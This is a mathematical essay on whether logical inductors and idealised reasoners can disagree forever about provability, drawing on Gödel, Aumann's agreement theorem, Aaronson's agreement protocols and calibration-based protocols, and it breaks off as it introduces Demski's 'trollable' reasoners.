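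A similar theorem covers programs that never stop. Suppose that S has no proof, and that a program searches for one and would halt if it found it. T cannot prove that the program runs for ever, so Ann and Bob can disagree about whether it does. But for any computable function f, both become almost certain by day n that it will not halt within f(n) steps. They would therefore nearly agree on the odds of finding a proof within a trillion years of searching, even if they disagreed widely on the odds of ever finding one.

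### Two inductors that never agree

Non-dogmatism keeps Ann's and Bob's limits away from 0 and 1, but it does not imply that the limits can differ. Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove that different limits are possible, though this seems to follow from a method they use for a different theorem. The argument below is a sketch, not a published proof.

Let X be any sentence independent of T, such as Prov(0=1). Let Ann be any logical inductor over T, and write P(Y) for her price for a sentence Y on a given day. Choose two positive fractions or whole numbers, a and b. Bob sets his price for Y on the same day at

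P′(Y) = [a × P(Y and X) + b × P(Y and not-X)] / [a × P(X) + b × P(not-X)].

In effect, Bob multiplies Ann's credence in every possibility where X is true by a, multiplies her credence in every other possibility by b, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If Ann's limit for X is 0.2, and Bob uses a = 16 and b = 1, then his limit is

(16 × 0.2) / (16 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 3.2/4 = 0.8.

We still have to show that Bob is a logical inductor. Suppose some trader exploited him. We can then build a copy of that trader that exploits Ann. Whenever the original buys a share of Y from Bob at a price p, the copy makes four trades with Ann:

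- It buys a shares of "Y and X" and b shares of "Y and not-X".
- It sells p × a shares of X and p × b shares of not-X.

Under the formula for Bob's price, the purchases cost exactly as much as the sales bring in. The copy's holdings are then worth a times the original's profit on its share if X is true, and b times that profit if X is false. When the original sells to Bob, the copy reverses all four trades.

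For example, suppose the original buys a share of X from Bob at 80 cents. Once its offsetting trades cancel, the copy has bought 3.2 shares of X from Ann at 20 cents a share and sold 0.8 shares of not-X at 80 cents a share. It pays 64 cents for the first and receives 64 cents for the second. If X is true, the original makes 20 cents and the copy makes $3.20, 16 times as much. If X is false, each loses 80 cents.

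The same holds when we add up all the trades. If the original's possible net worth never falls below −$10 and has no upper bound, then the copy's possible net worth never falls below −$160 and has no upper bound either. The copy would then exploit Ann. That is impossible because Ann is a logical inductor, so no trader exploits Bob.

### Prices outside the range from 0 to 1

The sketch assumes that Bob's formula always gives a price between 0 and 1. But Ann's prices obey the laws of probability only in the limit, and on an early day she might price "Y and X" above X. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that, on day 17, prices one sentence at 1 cent and the conjunction of that sentence with another at 12 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a conditional probability of 1,200%. Bob's formula can exceed 1 in the same way, though it cannot go below 0, because none of Ann's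 prices are negative.

They faced this problem when they proved that conditioning an inductor on a new sentence gives an inductor over T with that sentence added as an axiom. Their solution, which also works for Bob, is to cap his price at 1. If the original trader sells to him at the capped price, the copy can trade with Ann at the higher, uncapped price and do at least as well. If the original buys from him at $1 a share, it cannot make a profit, so the copy can refuse to buy.

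A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so the copy gradually reduces its purchases to zero as the uncapped price rises slightly above 1. This can make it do a little worse than the original. But by making the reduction steeper each day, it can keep the shortfall on day n below 1/2ⁿ dollars times the larger of a and b, so the total shortfall is finite.

The formula also fails when it would have Bob divide by 0. Ann's prices for X and not-X eventually add up to nearly 1, so this can happen on only finitely many days. Bob can post any prices on those days, because an inductor is still an inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days.

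### How far apart they can be

Bob can choose a and b so that his limit for X is as close as he likes to any number between 0 and 1. One inductor can end up 99% confident that PA is consistent and another 99% confident that it is not. The same argument works with more than two weights. For a finite list of independent sentences, Bob can choose a weight for each combination of truth values that T allows. His limits can then be as close as he likes to any credences that respect the logical relations T proves between those sentences.

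Garrabrant and colleagues give a lower bound of C/2ᵏ on an inductor's limit for any sentence that T does not refute, where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. The bound is therefore higher for sentences that are simple to state, such as Prov(0=1). But the constant C depends on the inductor, and reweighting can make it as small as we like, so the bound does not force Ann's and Bob's limits closer together.

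*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* showed that averaging two inductors can produce exploitable prices, but reweighting one inductor is a different operation. Anyone who can see Ann's prices can work out each of Bob's from four of hers, so neither has an advantage over the other. Even a trader who sees both sets of prices cannot exploit either of them, whereas such a trader could exploit at least one of the pair that disagreed about a new sentence every day.

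Ann and Bob also agree about everything except how likely X is. Suppose X is Prov(0=1). If both assume that PA is consistent, or both assume that it is inconsistent, their limiting credences in every other sentence are the same. Bob's credences differ from Ann's as if he had seen a piece of evidence 16 times as likely to appear if X is true as if it is false, but he has seen no such evidence.

### Why each other's opinions do not help

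Aumann's agents can disagree only while their credences are not common knowledge. Suppose Ann and Bob have read each other's programs. Bob's price for X on day n is the output of a finite computation, and T proves the output of every such computation. So Ann's limiting beliefs already include every price Bob ever posts, and his include every price of hers. Telling Ann all of Bob's prices would teach her nothing she wouldn't eventually work out herself.

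Bob's prices are also not evidence about X. His price on any given day is the same in every possibility that T allows, whether or not X is true there, so by Bayes' theorem seeing it gives Ann no reason to change her mind about X. In Aumann's example of the two coin tosses, by contrast, each person's figure depended on how a coin had landed. Ann may learn other things from Bob, such as the results of calculations that he has finished and she hasn't, but T settles those, so she would have learned them eventually.

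Ann and Bob each become almost certain of the other's approximate price at finite times, not just in the limit. For all large n, Bob's price for X on day n is between 0.79 and 0.81. T proves this for each such n, and writing the sentence down takes almost no time, so by provability induction Ann becomes almost certain of it by day n. Then "on day n, Ann is at least 99% sure that Bob's price is between 0.79 and 0.81" is also true for all large n, and T proves that too, so Bob becomes almost certain of it by day n. We can repeat this argument as often as we like, and it also works with Ann's price and the roles swapped.

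This is slightly weaker than common knowledge, because near-certainty is not knowledge and each further level may take longer to reach. But for any number of levels, there is a day after which Ann and Bob are almost certain of all of them and still differ by about 0.6. Both also know which way they disagree, unlike in the dispute about a new sentence every day.

Ann also does not expect Bob to persuade her later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's current price is close to the price it expects to post on any later day that a program can compute. If Ann expected Bob to persuade her eventually, her price would already be close to his.

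### Each other's limits

Bob's limiting price is different from his price on any given day. If it is 0.8, his prices eventually get close to 0.8 and stay there for ever, and no finite computation confirms this. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, points out that an inductor's limit need not be computable, and asks whether any inductor over PA can have accurate expectations about its own limit.

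He gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which Bob's program has an added instruction that sets all his prices to 0 for ever if he finds a contradiction in PA. PA is consistent, so the instruction never takes effect and his prices are the same as before. But PA cannot prove that it never takes effect. It proves only that Bob's limit for a trivial truth such as 1+1=2 is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Bob's expectation of this limit therefore tends to his credence that PA is consistent, which is 0.2, while Ann's tends to 0.8. The actual limit is 1, and both are certain of every price in the sequence that converges to it.

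If Ann and Bob learned that Bob's limit for 1+1=2 was 1, both would conclude that PA is consistent, which would end their dispute. But neither can learn this by running Bob's program, however long they run it. Accepting that the limit is 1 would amount to accepting a new axiom.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested a construction that might answer his question, then found a mistake in it. The commenter also sketched a proof that assuming Con(PA) makes almost no difference to the price an inductor expects to post on any later day that a program can specify. If the proof is correct, an inductor doesn't expect to learn anything about the consistency of PA from its future prices, even though it hasn't computed them yet.

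### The prior they do not share

Of Aumann's assumptions, only the common prior fails. In the limit, an inductor's prices amount to a probability distribution over the truth assignments consistent with T, each of which makes every sentence true or false. We can treat these assignments as Aumann's states. Ann and Bob have both learned all the theorems of T and nothing else, so neither can rule out any state, and each has a partition with a single cell. They would have the same credence in X if they had the same distribution over the states, but Bob's distribution is a reweighted version of Ann's, so their credences differ.

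This difference would survive any further computation, unlike one due to the errors that Hanson studied. But neither Ann nor Bob started with an explicit prior over these states. In our example, the difference comes from the arbitrary numbers 16 and 1. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, the limits for independent sentences depend on details such as how much weight each trader gets, and the criterion does not determine those weights.

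Ann and Bob would have a common prior if they ran the same program. One candidate is a *universal inductor*, which assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s. According to a post called *what are universal inductors again*, we can let each bit stand for a sentence and condition on the bits for proven theorems. The result is a logical inductor over whatever theory the theorems come from, such as PA or set theory. But there are many universal inductors, and the reweighting argument seems to apply to them too.

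Different universal inductors might still have limits within a constant factor of each other. With weights of 16 and 1, Bob's limiting credence in any sentence is between a quarter of Ann's and four times Ann's. The post *universal inductors* asks whether every pair has some constant, however large, such that neither inductor's limit for any finite string of bits is more than that many times the other's. The post leaves the question open. Even if the answer is yes, the constant could be different for each pair, and a factor of four already allows Ann to be at 20% and Bob at 80%.

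## Is there an endless supply of sentences to disagree about?

Ann and Bob can stay at 20% and 80% forever on whether T proves 0=1, but that is only one sentence. Whether there are infinitely many others depends on which sentences we count. Some are open only because nobody has searched long enough for a proof, while others stay open however long people search and whatever sensible axioms they add. Ann and Bob may also be equally unsure of an open sentence, in which case they don't disagree about it.

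From here on, suppose that T is Sigma-1 sound, so that it proves Prov(S) only if S really has a proof.

### Theorems with very long proofs

No program can decide which sentences are theorems of T. Suppose a program D always halted, printing "yes" for theorems and "no" for everything else. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "D prints 'no' when run on S". If D prints "no" on S, the steps of the computation can be turned into a proof in T that it does, so T proves S and D is wrong. If D prints "yes", T can prove that too, so T refutes S. Since T is consistent, S is not a theorem, and D is wrong in this case as well.

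The first incompleteness theorem follows, because if every sentence S could be proved or refuted, searching for proofs of S and not-S side by side would decide every case. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) calls this the computer scientist's proof.

Undecidability also rules out any computable limit on the length of proofs. This holds even if the limit has finitely many exceptions, because a program could store them in a list. So for any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems have no proof of at most f(n) symbols, where n is the number of symbols in the theorem. Even if Ann and Bob searched every proof up to that length before arguing about a sentence, they would miss the proofs of infinitely many theorems.

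There are only finitely many sentences of n symbols, so there is a limit to how long the shortest proof of any theorem among them can be, though nobody can compute it in general. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) gives such a limit in terms of the Busy Beaver function, which is the longest time that any halting program of a given size runs. If someone told Ann and Bob the limit for sentences of 50 symbols, a finite search would settle every dispute about whether a sentence of that length is provable.

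It is easy to write down a theorem that has no short proof. Let G be the sentence

"This sentence has no proof in T of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

If G had a proof in T of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, T would also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G. T is consistent, so G has no such proof and is therefore true. G does have a longer proof in T, which checks every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirms that none proves G. Nobody could write this proof out, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a computer-checked result of this kind, with the value of any computable function in place of 10¹⁰⁰.

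But Ann and Bob would not argue for long about whether G is provable. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* presents a short argument of Parikh's that it is. Suppose G had no proof. Then it would have no proof of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, so it would be true, and checking every string shorter than that would prove it. So G has a proof. This argument can be carried out in T, so T has a fairly short proof of Prov(G), even though every proof of G has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

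To show that provability is hard to judge, we must therefore rule out short proofs of Prov(S) as well as short proofs of S. The argument about f still works, because T proves Prov(S) exactly when it proves S. If all but finitely many theorems S had a proof of Prov(S) within a computable bound, a program could again decide which sentences are theorems. More generally, any program that always prints "provable", "not provable" or "don't know", and is never wrong, must print "don't know" for infinitely many sentences.

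A theorem can lack a short proof without referring to itself. Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, studies a principle about colourings of finite sets. The principle is true, and PA proves each instance of it but not the principle itself. Some instances have short and natural proofs that use induction for formulas of a certain complexity. Freund shows that with induction only for formulas one level simpler, every proof of certain instances is "ridiculously long".

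Theorems with long proofs do not always cause disagreement. If we replace 10¹⁰⁰ in G by f(n), for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., we get a sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly. By provability induction, two logical inductors become almost certain of the nth theorem by day n, however fast f grows. The unequal inductors disagreed about a new sentence every day only because their sequence mixed theorems with non-theorems in a way that kept one of them from telling the two apart.

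### Adding axioms

T never proves that any given sentence has no proof in T. Mathematicians who believe that T is consistent can add Con(T) as an axiom, and the new theory proves that T has no proof of 0=1, or of anything else that T refutes. Perhaps a better choice of axioms would settle every question about provability in T, or all but finitely many.

Let U be any consistent theory that includes T and has a computable list of axioms. Then there are infinitely many sentences that T does not prove and that U does not prove to be unprovable in T. If T proves S, then U proves Prov(S), so U cannot also prove not-Prov(S) because it is consistent. So whenever U proves not-Prov(S), S has no proof in T. Now suppose U proved not-Prov(S) for all but finitely many of the sentences S that T does not prove. A program could then decide which sentences are theorems of T by storing the exceptions and, for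 any other sentence S, searching for a proof of S in T and a proof of not-Prov(S) in U until it found one. No program can decide this, so there must be infinitely many exceptions. If U is also Sigma-1 sound, it does not prove Prov(S) for these exceptions either, so it leaves open whether T proves them.

In *The pattern of consistency strength for membership in a computably enumerable set*, Hamkins and Stonestrom (2026) give this argument for any set whose members a program can list but whose membership no program can decide. They point out that U can be the usual set theory plus large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist.

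This shows that unsettled sentences exist but does not produce one. A stronger property of the set of unprovable sentences lets us construct one. A set is *productive* if there is a program that, given any program L that lists only members of the set, outputs a member that L does not list. For the set of unprovable sentences, the program outputs a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "L lists S". If L listed S, T could verify this and would therefore prove S, but L lists only unprovable sentences. So L does not list S, which makes S a false claim that some search succeeds. Since T is Sigma-1 sound, it does not prove S.

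Now let L list every sentence that U proves to have no proof in T. The recipe gives a sentence S that has no proof in T, but U does not prove this. Ann can add not-Prov(S) to U as an axiom. If U proved only truths about numbers, the extended theory does too, and the recipe gives her another sentence. Even if she continues for ever and collects all the new axioms in a single theory, a program can list those axioms, so the recipe still applies. Emil Post studied this phenomenon in 1944 and concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative".

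### Adding consistency again and again

The most natural axioms to add are claims of consistency. We can add Con(T) to T, then add the claim that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. Each theory is strictly stronger than the one before by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes. T + Con(T) proves that T proves neither 0=1 nor Con(T). The next theory also proves that T does not prove its own inconsistency, which T + Con(T) leaves open. Even the theory that includes all these axioms has a computable list of axioms, so it still leaves infinitely many questions open.

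We can then add the claim that this infinite theory is consistent. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh 2021) describes a theorem of Alan Turing's that seems to show that, for every true sentence of the form "no search succeeds", some version of this next theory proves it. These sentences include every true not-Prov(S).

The word "version" matters here because, to express a theory's consistency in arithmetic, we have to specify a program that lists its axioms. Two programs can list the same axioms even though T cannot prove that they do. For example, let S be a sentence with no proof in T, and consider a program that lists the axioms of T but adds 0=1 if it ever finds a proof of S. Since S has no proof, the program lists exactly the axioms of T. But the consistency claim expressed with this program implies that S has no proof.

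Turing's proof uses a more elaborate trick of this kind. Walsh explains that the consistency claims contribute nothing to it, because the truth of the target sentence is already coded into the description of the axioms. If Bob suspects that S has a proof, he will also suspect that Ann's program adds 0=1, and he will reject her new axiom for the same reason that he rejects not-Prov(S). Turing wrote that the theorem was "of no value". He suggested using only certain carefully chosen descriptions, but he admitted, according to *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024), that this restriction means giving up on classifying all the true sentences of this form.

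### Counting without padding

If Ann and Bob disagree about Prov(S), they also disagree about Prov(S and 1=1), Prov(S and 1=1 and 1=1), and so on. This makes the supply of disputes endless, but only trivially. We can exclude such copies by treating two provability claims as one if T proves them equivalent. Kurahashi (2021) notes in *Some observations on the FGH theorem* that if T proves two sentences equivalent, PA proves that one is provable if and only if the other is. The claims about S and its padded versions therefore count as one.

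For theorems, this way of counting is too strict. T proves every theorem equivalent to every other, so all of them would count as one. But Ann may be unable to see that two theorems are equivalent without proving both. A fairer rule treats sentences as copies only if their equivalence has a short proof, meaning one within some computable bound. Padded versions of a sentence easily meet this condition. Infinitely many theorems still count as different under this rule. Otherwise, we could choose finitely many theorems such that every theorem had a short proof of its equivalence to one of them. Adding the proof of the chosen theorem would then give every theorem a proof within a computable bound, and no such bound exists.

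For questions that stay open forever, we can use provable equivalence with no limit on proof length. Let C₁ be Con(T), C₂ be Con(T + C₁), C₃ be Con(T + C₂), and so on. Each sentence is equivalent to the negation of a provability claim, because T + C₁ is inconsistent exactly when T refutes C₁.

| Consistency claim | Provability claim it denies | Meaning of the provability claim |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Prov(0=1) | T is inconsistent |
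| C₂ | Prov(not-C₁) | T proves that T is inconsistent |
| C₃ | Prov(not-C₂) | T proves that T + Con(T) is inconsistent |

Each provability claim in the table implies the one below it, but T does not prove the reverse implications. If it did, it would prove, for example, that C₁ implies C₂, and T + C₁ would then prove its own consistency. But T + C₁ is consistent because T is Sigma-1 sound, so it cannot prove its own consistency. The same argument works further down the table, so the list contains infinitely many provability claims, no two of which T proves equivalent.

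These claims are still connected, since anyone who accepts one must accept all the later ones. Hamkins and Stonestrom's results give an endless list without such connections. They describe a program that searches for a proof in PA + Con(PA) that the program itself will never pick a certain number. If it finds such a proof, it immediately picks that number. If there were such a proof, PA could verify that the program picked the forbidden number, and PA + Con(PA) would be inconsistent. So there is no such proof and the program never picks anything, but PA + Con(PA) cannot rule out any particular number. The list consists of the claims "PA proves that the program does not pick 0", "PA proves that the program does not pick 1", and so on. By their main theorem, PA does not prove that any of these claims implies any other.

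### Which other questions are questions of provability

These examples are rather contrived, but many natural questions are equivalent to questions about provability. The Friedman–Goldfarb–Harrington theorem covers every claim R of the form "some search succeeds", such as the claim that a given program halts. For each such R, there is a sentence F such that PA + Con(T) proves that R is true if and only if F has a proof in T.

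The proof uses a machine that goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, checking first whether each one makes the search in R succeed, and then whether it codes a proof of F. Let F be the sentence "the search succeeds before the machine finds a proof of F". The proof does not use R itself as F because that would require more than the consistency of T. If R is true, T proves it, but a proof of R in T guarantees that R is true only if T is Sigma-1 sound, and a consistent theory may not be.

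- Suppose the search succeeds. If the machine has not already found a proof of F, then F is true, and T can prove F by following the machine up to that point. So F has a proof either way.
- Suppose F has a proof, but the search has not succeeded by the time the machine finds it. T can verify this too, so it refutes F as well as proving it. If T is consistent, then, the search must have succeeded.

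Hamkins and Stonestrom use a version of the theorem to find a program p for which PA proves an equivalence: the usual axioms of set theory are consistent if and only if PA does not prove that p runs forever. The same is true of set theory with large cardinals, for a different program. Two set theorists who disagree about whether a large cardinal axiom is consistent therefore also disagree about whether PA, a far weaker theory, proves that a particular program runs forever.

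The theorem does not extend to more complex claims, such as "this program halts on every input". Joosten (2015) proves versions for such claims in *Turing jumps through provability*, but they replace provability in T with provability from T plus all true sentences up to a certain complexity, and no program can list those axioms.

### Which open sentences Ann and Bob dispute

If Ann and Bob run the same inductor, they have no lasting disagreements, no matter how many sentences are open. Even if they disagree about X, they can agree about some other open sentence Y, as long as each thinks X has no bearing on Y.

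One lasting disagreement always leads to others. Suppose Ann's limit for X is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.8, and take any sentence Y. An inductor's limit for X is the sum of its limits for "X and Y" and "X and not-Y". Bob's limits for these two sentences therefore add up to 0.6 more than Ann's, so he and Ann differ by at least 0.3 on one of them. In general, if they differ by d on X, they differ by at least d/2 on "X and Y" or on "X and not-Y".

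To get a new dispute this way, we have to choose a Y that T + X neither proves nor refutes. Such a Y always exists by the first incompleteness theorem, because T + X is a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms. But if T is PA and X is the claim that PA is inconsistent, Goodstein's theorem would not work as Y, because PA proves that it implies the consistency of PA. With this choice, PA refutes "X and Y" and proves that "X and not-Y" is equivalent to X.

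We can then split the disputed half with another sentence, and repeat this forever. Each new disputed sentence is strictly stronger than the last, so no two are equivalent. However, the guaranteed difference halves each time and is below 0.001 after ten splits. The new sentences also may not be about provability. For example, "X and not-Y" may combine the claim that one search succeeds with the claim that another fails, which need not be equivalent to any provability claim.

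In the example where Bob reweights Ann's credences by factors of 16 and 1, his limits for Prov(0=1), Prov(not-C₁), Prov(not-C₂) and so on each exceed Ann's by three quarters of her limit for the corresponding consistency claim, as a short calculation from the weights shows. For Prov(0=1), the difference is three quarters of 0.8, or 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list some sentences that are jointly consistent with T, an inductor's limits for them all stay above some fixed positive number. The consistency claims meet this condition, so this list does better: Ann and Bob differ by more than some fixed positive amount on every corresponding provability claim.

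Whenever two inductors disagree about one provability claim, Hamkins and Stonestrom's program seems to give infinitely many disputes that are almost as large. The argument is again a sketch, not a published proof. Let X be Prov(S), where S has no proof, and let Ann's and Bob's limits for X be 0.2 and 0.8. Change the program so that it searches for proofs in T + not-Prov(S), and let Zₙ be the sentence "the program picks n". As before, T + not-Prov(S) refutes none of these sentences.

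The program picks at most one number, so Ann's limits for Z₀, Z₁, Z₂, … add up to at most 1. Fewer than 100 of them can be above 0.01, and the same is true of Bob's. For all the remaining n, Ann's limit for "X or Zₙ" is between 0.2 and 0.21, and Bob's is between 0.8 and 0.81. Their limits therefore differ by at least 0.59 on infinitely many sentences.

No two of these sentences are equivalent in T. Suppose T proved that "X or Z₅" is equivalent to "X or Z₆". If X were false and the program picked 5, it would also have to pick 6, but it never picks both. So T + not-Prov(S) would refute Z₅, and we know it does not.

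Each of them is also equivalent to a provability claim. "X or Zₙ" means that at least one of two searches succeeds, and we can run both as a single search. The Friedman–Goldfarb–Harrington theorem then gives a sentence F such that "X or Zₙ" is equivalent to Prov(F) if T is consistent. If T is inconsistent, every sentence has a proof, so X and Prov(F) are both true and the equivalence still holds. The equivalence is therefore provable in T without the assumption that T is consistent.

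These disputes are about different sentences, but they all come from the original dispute about S. If Ann and Bob both accepted that S has no proof, "X or Zₙ" would reduce to Zₙ, and for large n both would give it almost no credence. In the example with weights of 16 and 1, accepting Con(PA) would end all their lasting disagreements. Infinitely many questions about provability in PA would still be open, but Ann and Bob would be equally unsure about each of them.

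## Does exchanging opinions or proofs end the disagreement?

If Ann has a proof of S in T, she can end the dispute by showing it to Bob. If Bob thinks that S has no proof in T, he can't end the dispute the same way, because T never proves that a sentence has no proof in T. He has to appeal to something beyond T, or tell Ann his credence and hope that she treats it as evidence.

### What each side can show

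Finding a proof can take centuries, but a computer can quickly check any proof short enough to write out. If every proof of S is too long to write out, Ann may still have a short proof of Prov(S). For example, every proof of the sentence G has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, but Prov(G) has a short proof. A proof of Prov(S) should convince Bob that S is provable only if he believes that T is Sigma-1 sound.

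How Bob can show Ann that S has no proof depends on S. If T refutes S, he can show her a proof of not-S. If S is independent of T, he may be able to prove this in a stronger theory, as Kirby and Paris did for Goodstein's theorem. Either way, Ann must accept at least that T is consistent to conclude that S has no proof. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that T is inconsistent, and Bob proves to her that S has no proof if T is consistent. Her credence in Prov(S) then falls only to 20%, because an inconsistent theory proves everything.

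Bob can do better with a weaker claim, for example that S has no proof shorter than a billion symbols. The record of a complete search would establish this, and Ann could check it without trusting anything beyond T. But nobody could carry out a search that large, so Bob would need a cleverer argument, and there may not be a short one.

### Taking turns to announce credences

Suppose neither of them has a proof, and they take turns announcing their credences in Prov(S), each updating on the other's last announcement. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two ideal agents with a common prior and finite information partitions reach the same credence after finitely many announcements. Whenever the listener learns something new from an announcement, at least one cell of the listener's partition splits, and a finite partition can be split only finitely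 many times. Once no further announcement would split a cell, both credences are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

Aumann's example has four equally likely states. Ann can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob can tell whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The event in dispute is {1, 4}, and the actual state is 1.

| Turn | Speaker | Credence | States not publicly ruled out |
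|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | Bob | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Ann | 1/2 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Bob | 1/2 | 1, 2 |

Bob learns nothing from Ann's opening 1/2, because she would have said it in any state. Bob's 1/3 rules out state 4, where he would have said 1. Ann then repeats her 1/2, which rules out state 3. In that state, she would have learned from Bob's 1/3 that the event had not happened, and she would have said 0. So Bob moves to 1/2.

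For any number of rounds, there is an example in which both agents repeat the same conflicting credences for that long and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) shows that almost any finite sequence of credences could come from two ideal agents with a common prior. In one of its examples, both agents say 1/4 twice and then say 3/4. A transcript of Ann and Bob's argument therefore cannot show that either is irrational, however oddly their opinions change.

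They exclude only sequences in which one agent announces a credence of 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree. They explain that certainty is "tantamount to claiming a proof". This exclusion is reasonable for ideal agents but not for people. If Ann announces that she is certain, Bob may want to check her proof for gaps before he gives up his own view.

Ann and Bob can also reach the same credence without using everything they know. Suppose two long computations each print 0 or 1, and S is the statement that the two outputs are equal. Ann has run one computation and Bob the other, and each thinks the other's output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both announce a credence of 1/2 in S, so they agree, but neither learns anything from the other's announcement. If they had told each other their outputs instead, they would have known whether S was true, and therefore whether PA proves it.

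Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that, with probability 1, a single exchange of credences leads to the same answer as pooling the information, so such cases are rare. In the example, it would be enough for Ann to think that Bob's computation prints 1 with probability 0.51. Her credence in S would then be 0.51 if her output was 1 and 0.49 if it was 0, so Bob could infer her output from the credence she announced.

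But Bob can infer what she knows from her 0.51 only if he knows exactly what she would have said in every other case. The post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* argues that this makes the method unrealistic for people, because one mistake about the other person's partition ruins every later inference. It recommends that people tell each other their evidence instead. Mathematicians do much the same when they exchange lemmas and failed attempts rather than percentages.

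### How long the conversation takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that Ann and Bob can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on how much they know. If they take turns announcing their credences, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages for the two credences to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as measured by the common prior. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. Aaronson had begun with the conjecture that honest, rational people disagree because reaching agreement, though it takes finitely many steps, could take longer than their lifetimes. He found that this was not the reason.

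The proof tracks the square of an agent's credence, averaged over states according to the prior. This average increases as she learns more, because her credences spread out towards 0 and 1. When Ann announces her credence, Bob's new credence takes everything in hers into account, so the average square of his credence exceeds that of hers by the average squared difference between them. If they still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². The average square can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

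Ann and Bob can also exchange rough comparisons instead of exact numbers. Aaronson has them imagine an onlooker who shares their prior and hears everything they say but has no private information. Each of them reports only whether their own credence is well above, well below or close to the onlooker's, which takes two bits. The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²). The constant in his proof is 3,072, but he did not try to reduce it.

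In some cases, announcing credences takes nearly 1/ε² messages when a different protocol would take only two. Exact agreement can take far more communication, since in the worst case Ann and Bob have to tell each other everything they know. The guarantee also depends on the prior, so they may fail to agree if the actual state is one they both considered extremely unlikely.

A short conversation doesn't help if its messages take too long to compute, so Aaronson also gives a protocol for agents with limited computing power. Ann estimates her credence by drawing random states from those she considers possible and counting how often the event happens in them. Sampling error could make her send the wrong message if her exact credence were very close to the boundary between two messages. Both agents therefore add random noise to what they announce, which hides small errors without preventing agreement.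 Even a referee with unlimited computing power who knew the actual state and had the full transcript could hardly tell the agents from ideal Bayesians who add the same noise.

The amount of computation does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.1, that expression equals a billion. Aaronson admits the procedure is not practical, though he expects others can improve it considerably.

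### Why provability does not fit the protocol

Aaronson assumes that Ann and Bob can quickly evaluate the disputed variable in any given state. He also assumes that they can quickly draw a random state, with the right probabilities, from those that either of them considers possible. He argues that without these abilities they could hardly have formed an opinion.

Both abilities are hard to have when the dispute is about whether S has a proof in T. If every state is logically possible, Ann cannot evaluate the variable in any state without finding out whether S has a proof, and no program can do that for every S. Aaronson allows the agents to approximate the variable, but this variable is either 0 or 1, so a good approximation reveals whether S has a proof.

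With impossible worlds, evaluating the variable is easy, because Ann only has to look up whether "S has a proof" counts as true in a given world. Sampling is now the hard part. The example of the two tests had only eight worlds, but a working mathematician might know thousands of lemmas that connect the sentences she cares about. If her worlds satisfy those lemmas, drawing even one means finding truth values that make all the lemmas true together. This is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Ann would also have to draw worlds from Bob's point of view, using the lemmas he knows.

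The protocol also assumes a common prior, so it does not bring the two inductors that settle at 20% and 80% to agreement. Each already predicts the other's announced prices, so the announcements do not change its own prices.

### Calibration instead of a common prior

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth drop the common prior and replace Bayesian rationality with a form of *calibration*, meaning roughly that an event happens on 70% of the days on which a forecaster gives it 70%. Each day, Ann and Bob exchange forecasts about a new event until they nearly agree. Each person's forecasts must also be calibrated on the days when the other has just given a particular figure. For example, the event should happen on about 70% of the days when Ann says 70% after Bob has said 40%. A forecaster can achieve this by keeping records and correcting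 her errors, without modelling how the other person thinks. Under this weaker assumption, Collina and her coauthors recover Aaronson's result about how quickly the two agree.

*Collaborative Prediction*, a 2025 sequel with additional coauthors, shows how two forecasters who see different features of the same cases can use such exchanges to become more accurate than either would be alone.

This approach suits recurring disagreements. If a new number arrives every morning and Ann judges by its length whether it is prime, she can learn that more of the numbers are prime on days when Bob gives a higher probability. The approach could also help Bob in the case where he was the weaker of two inductors that disagreed about a new sentence every day. Each sentence was about the price that Bob's program posts, so once that price is fixed, Bob himself can listen to Ann, learn over time that she is always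 right, and adopt her answer.

But Ann and Bob need known outcomes to calibrate their forecasts. If S has no proof, they can never score their forecasts of Prov(S), so they cannot learn from their errors about such sentences. They could count a sentence as unprovable after a century without a proof, but they would then be forecasting whether a proof is found within a century rather than whether one exists.

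### Swaying someone with true theorems

Ann and Bob could exchange theorems instead of opinions. Anyone can check a theorem's proof, but each new theorem may not bring them closer to the truth. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski, a researcher on logical uncertainty, shows that someone who chooses which theorems to show, whom he calls a troll, can push certain reasoners' credences up and down forever without lying.

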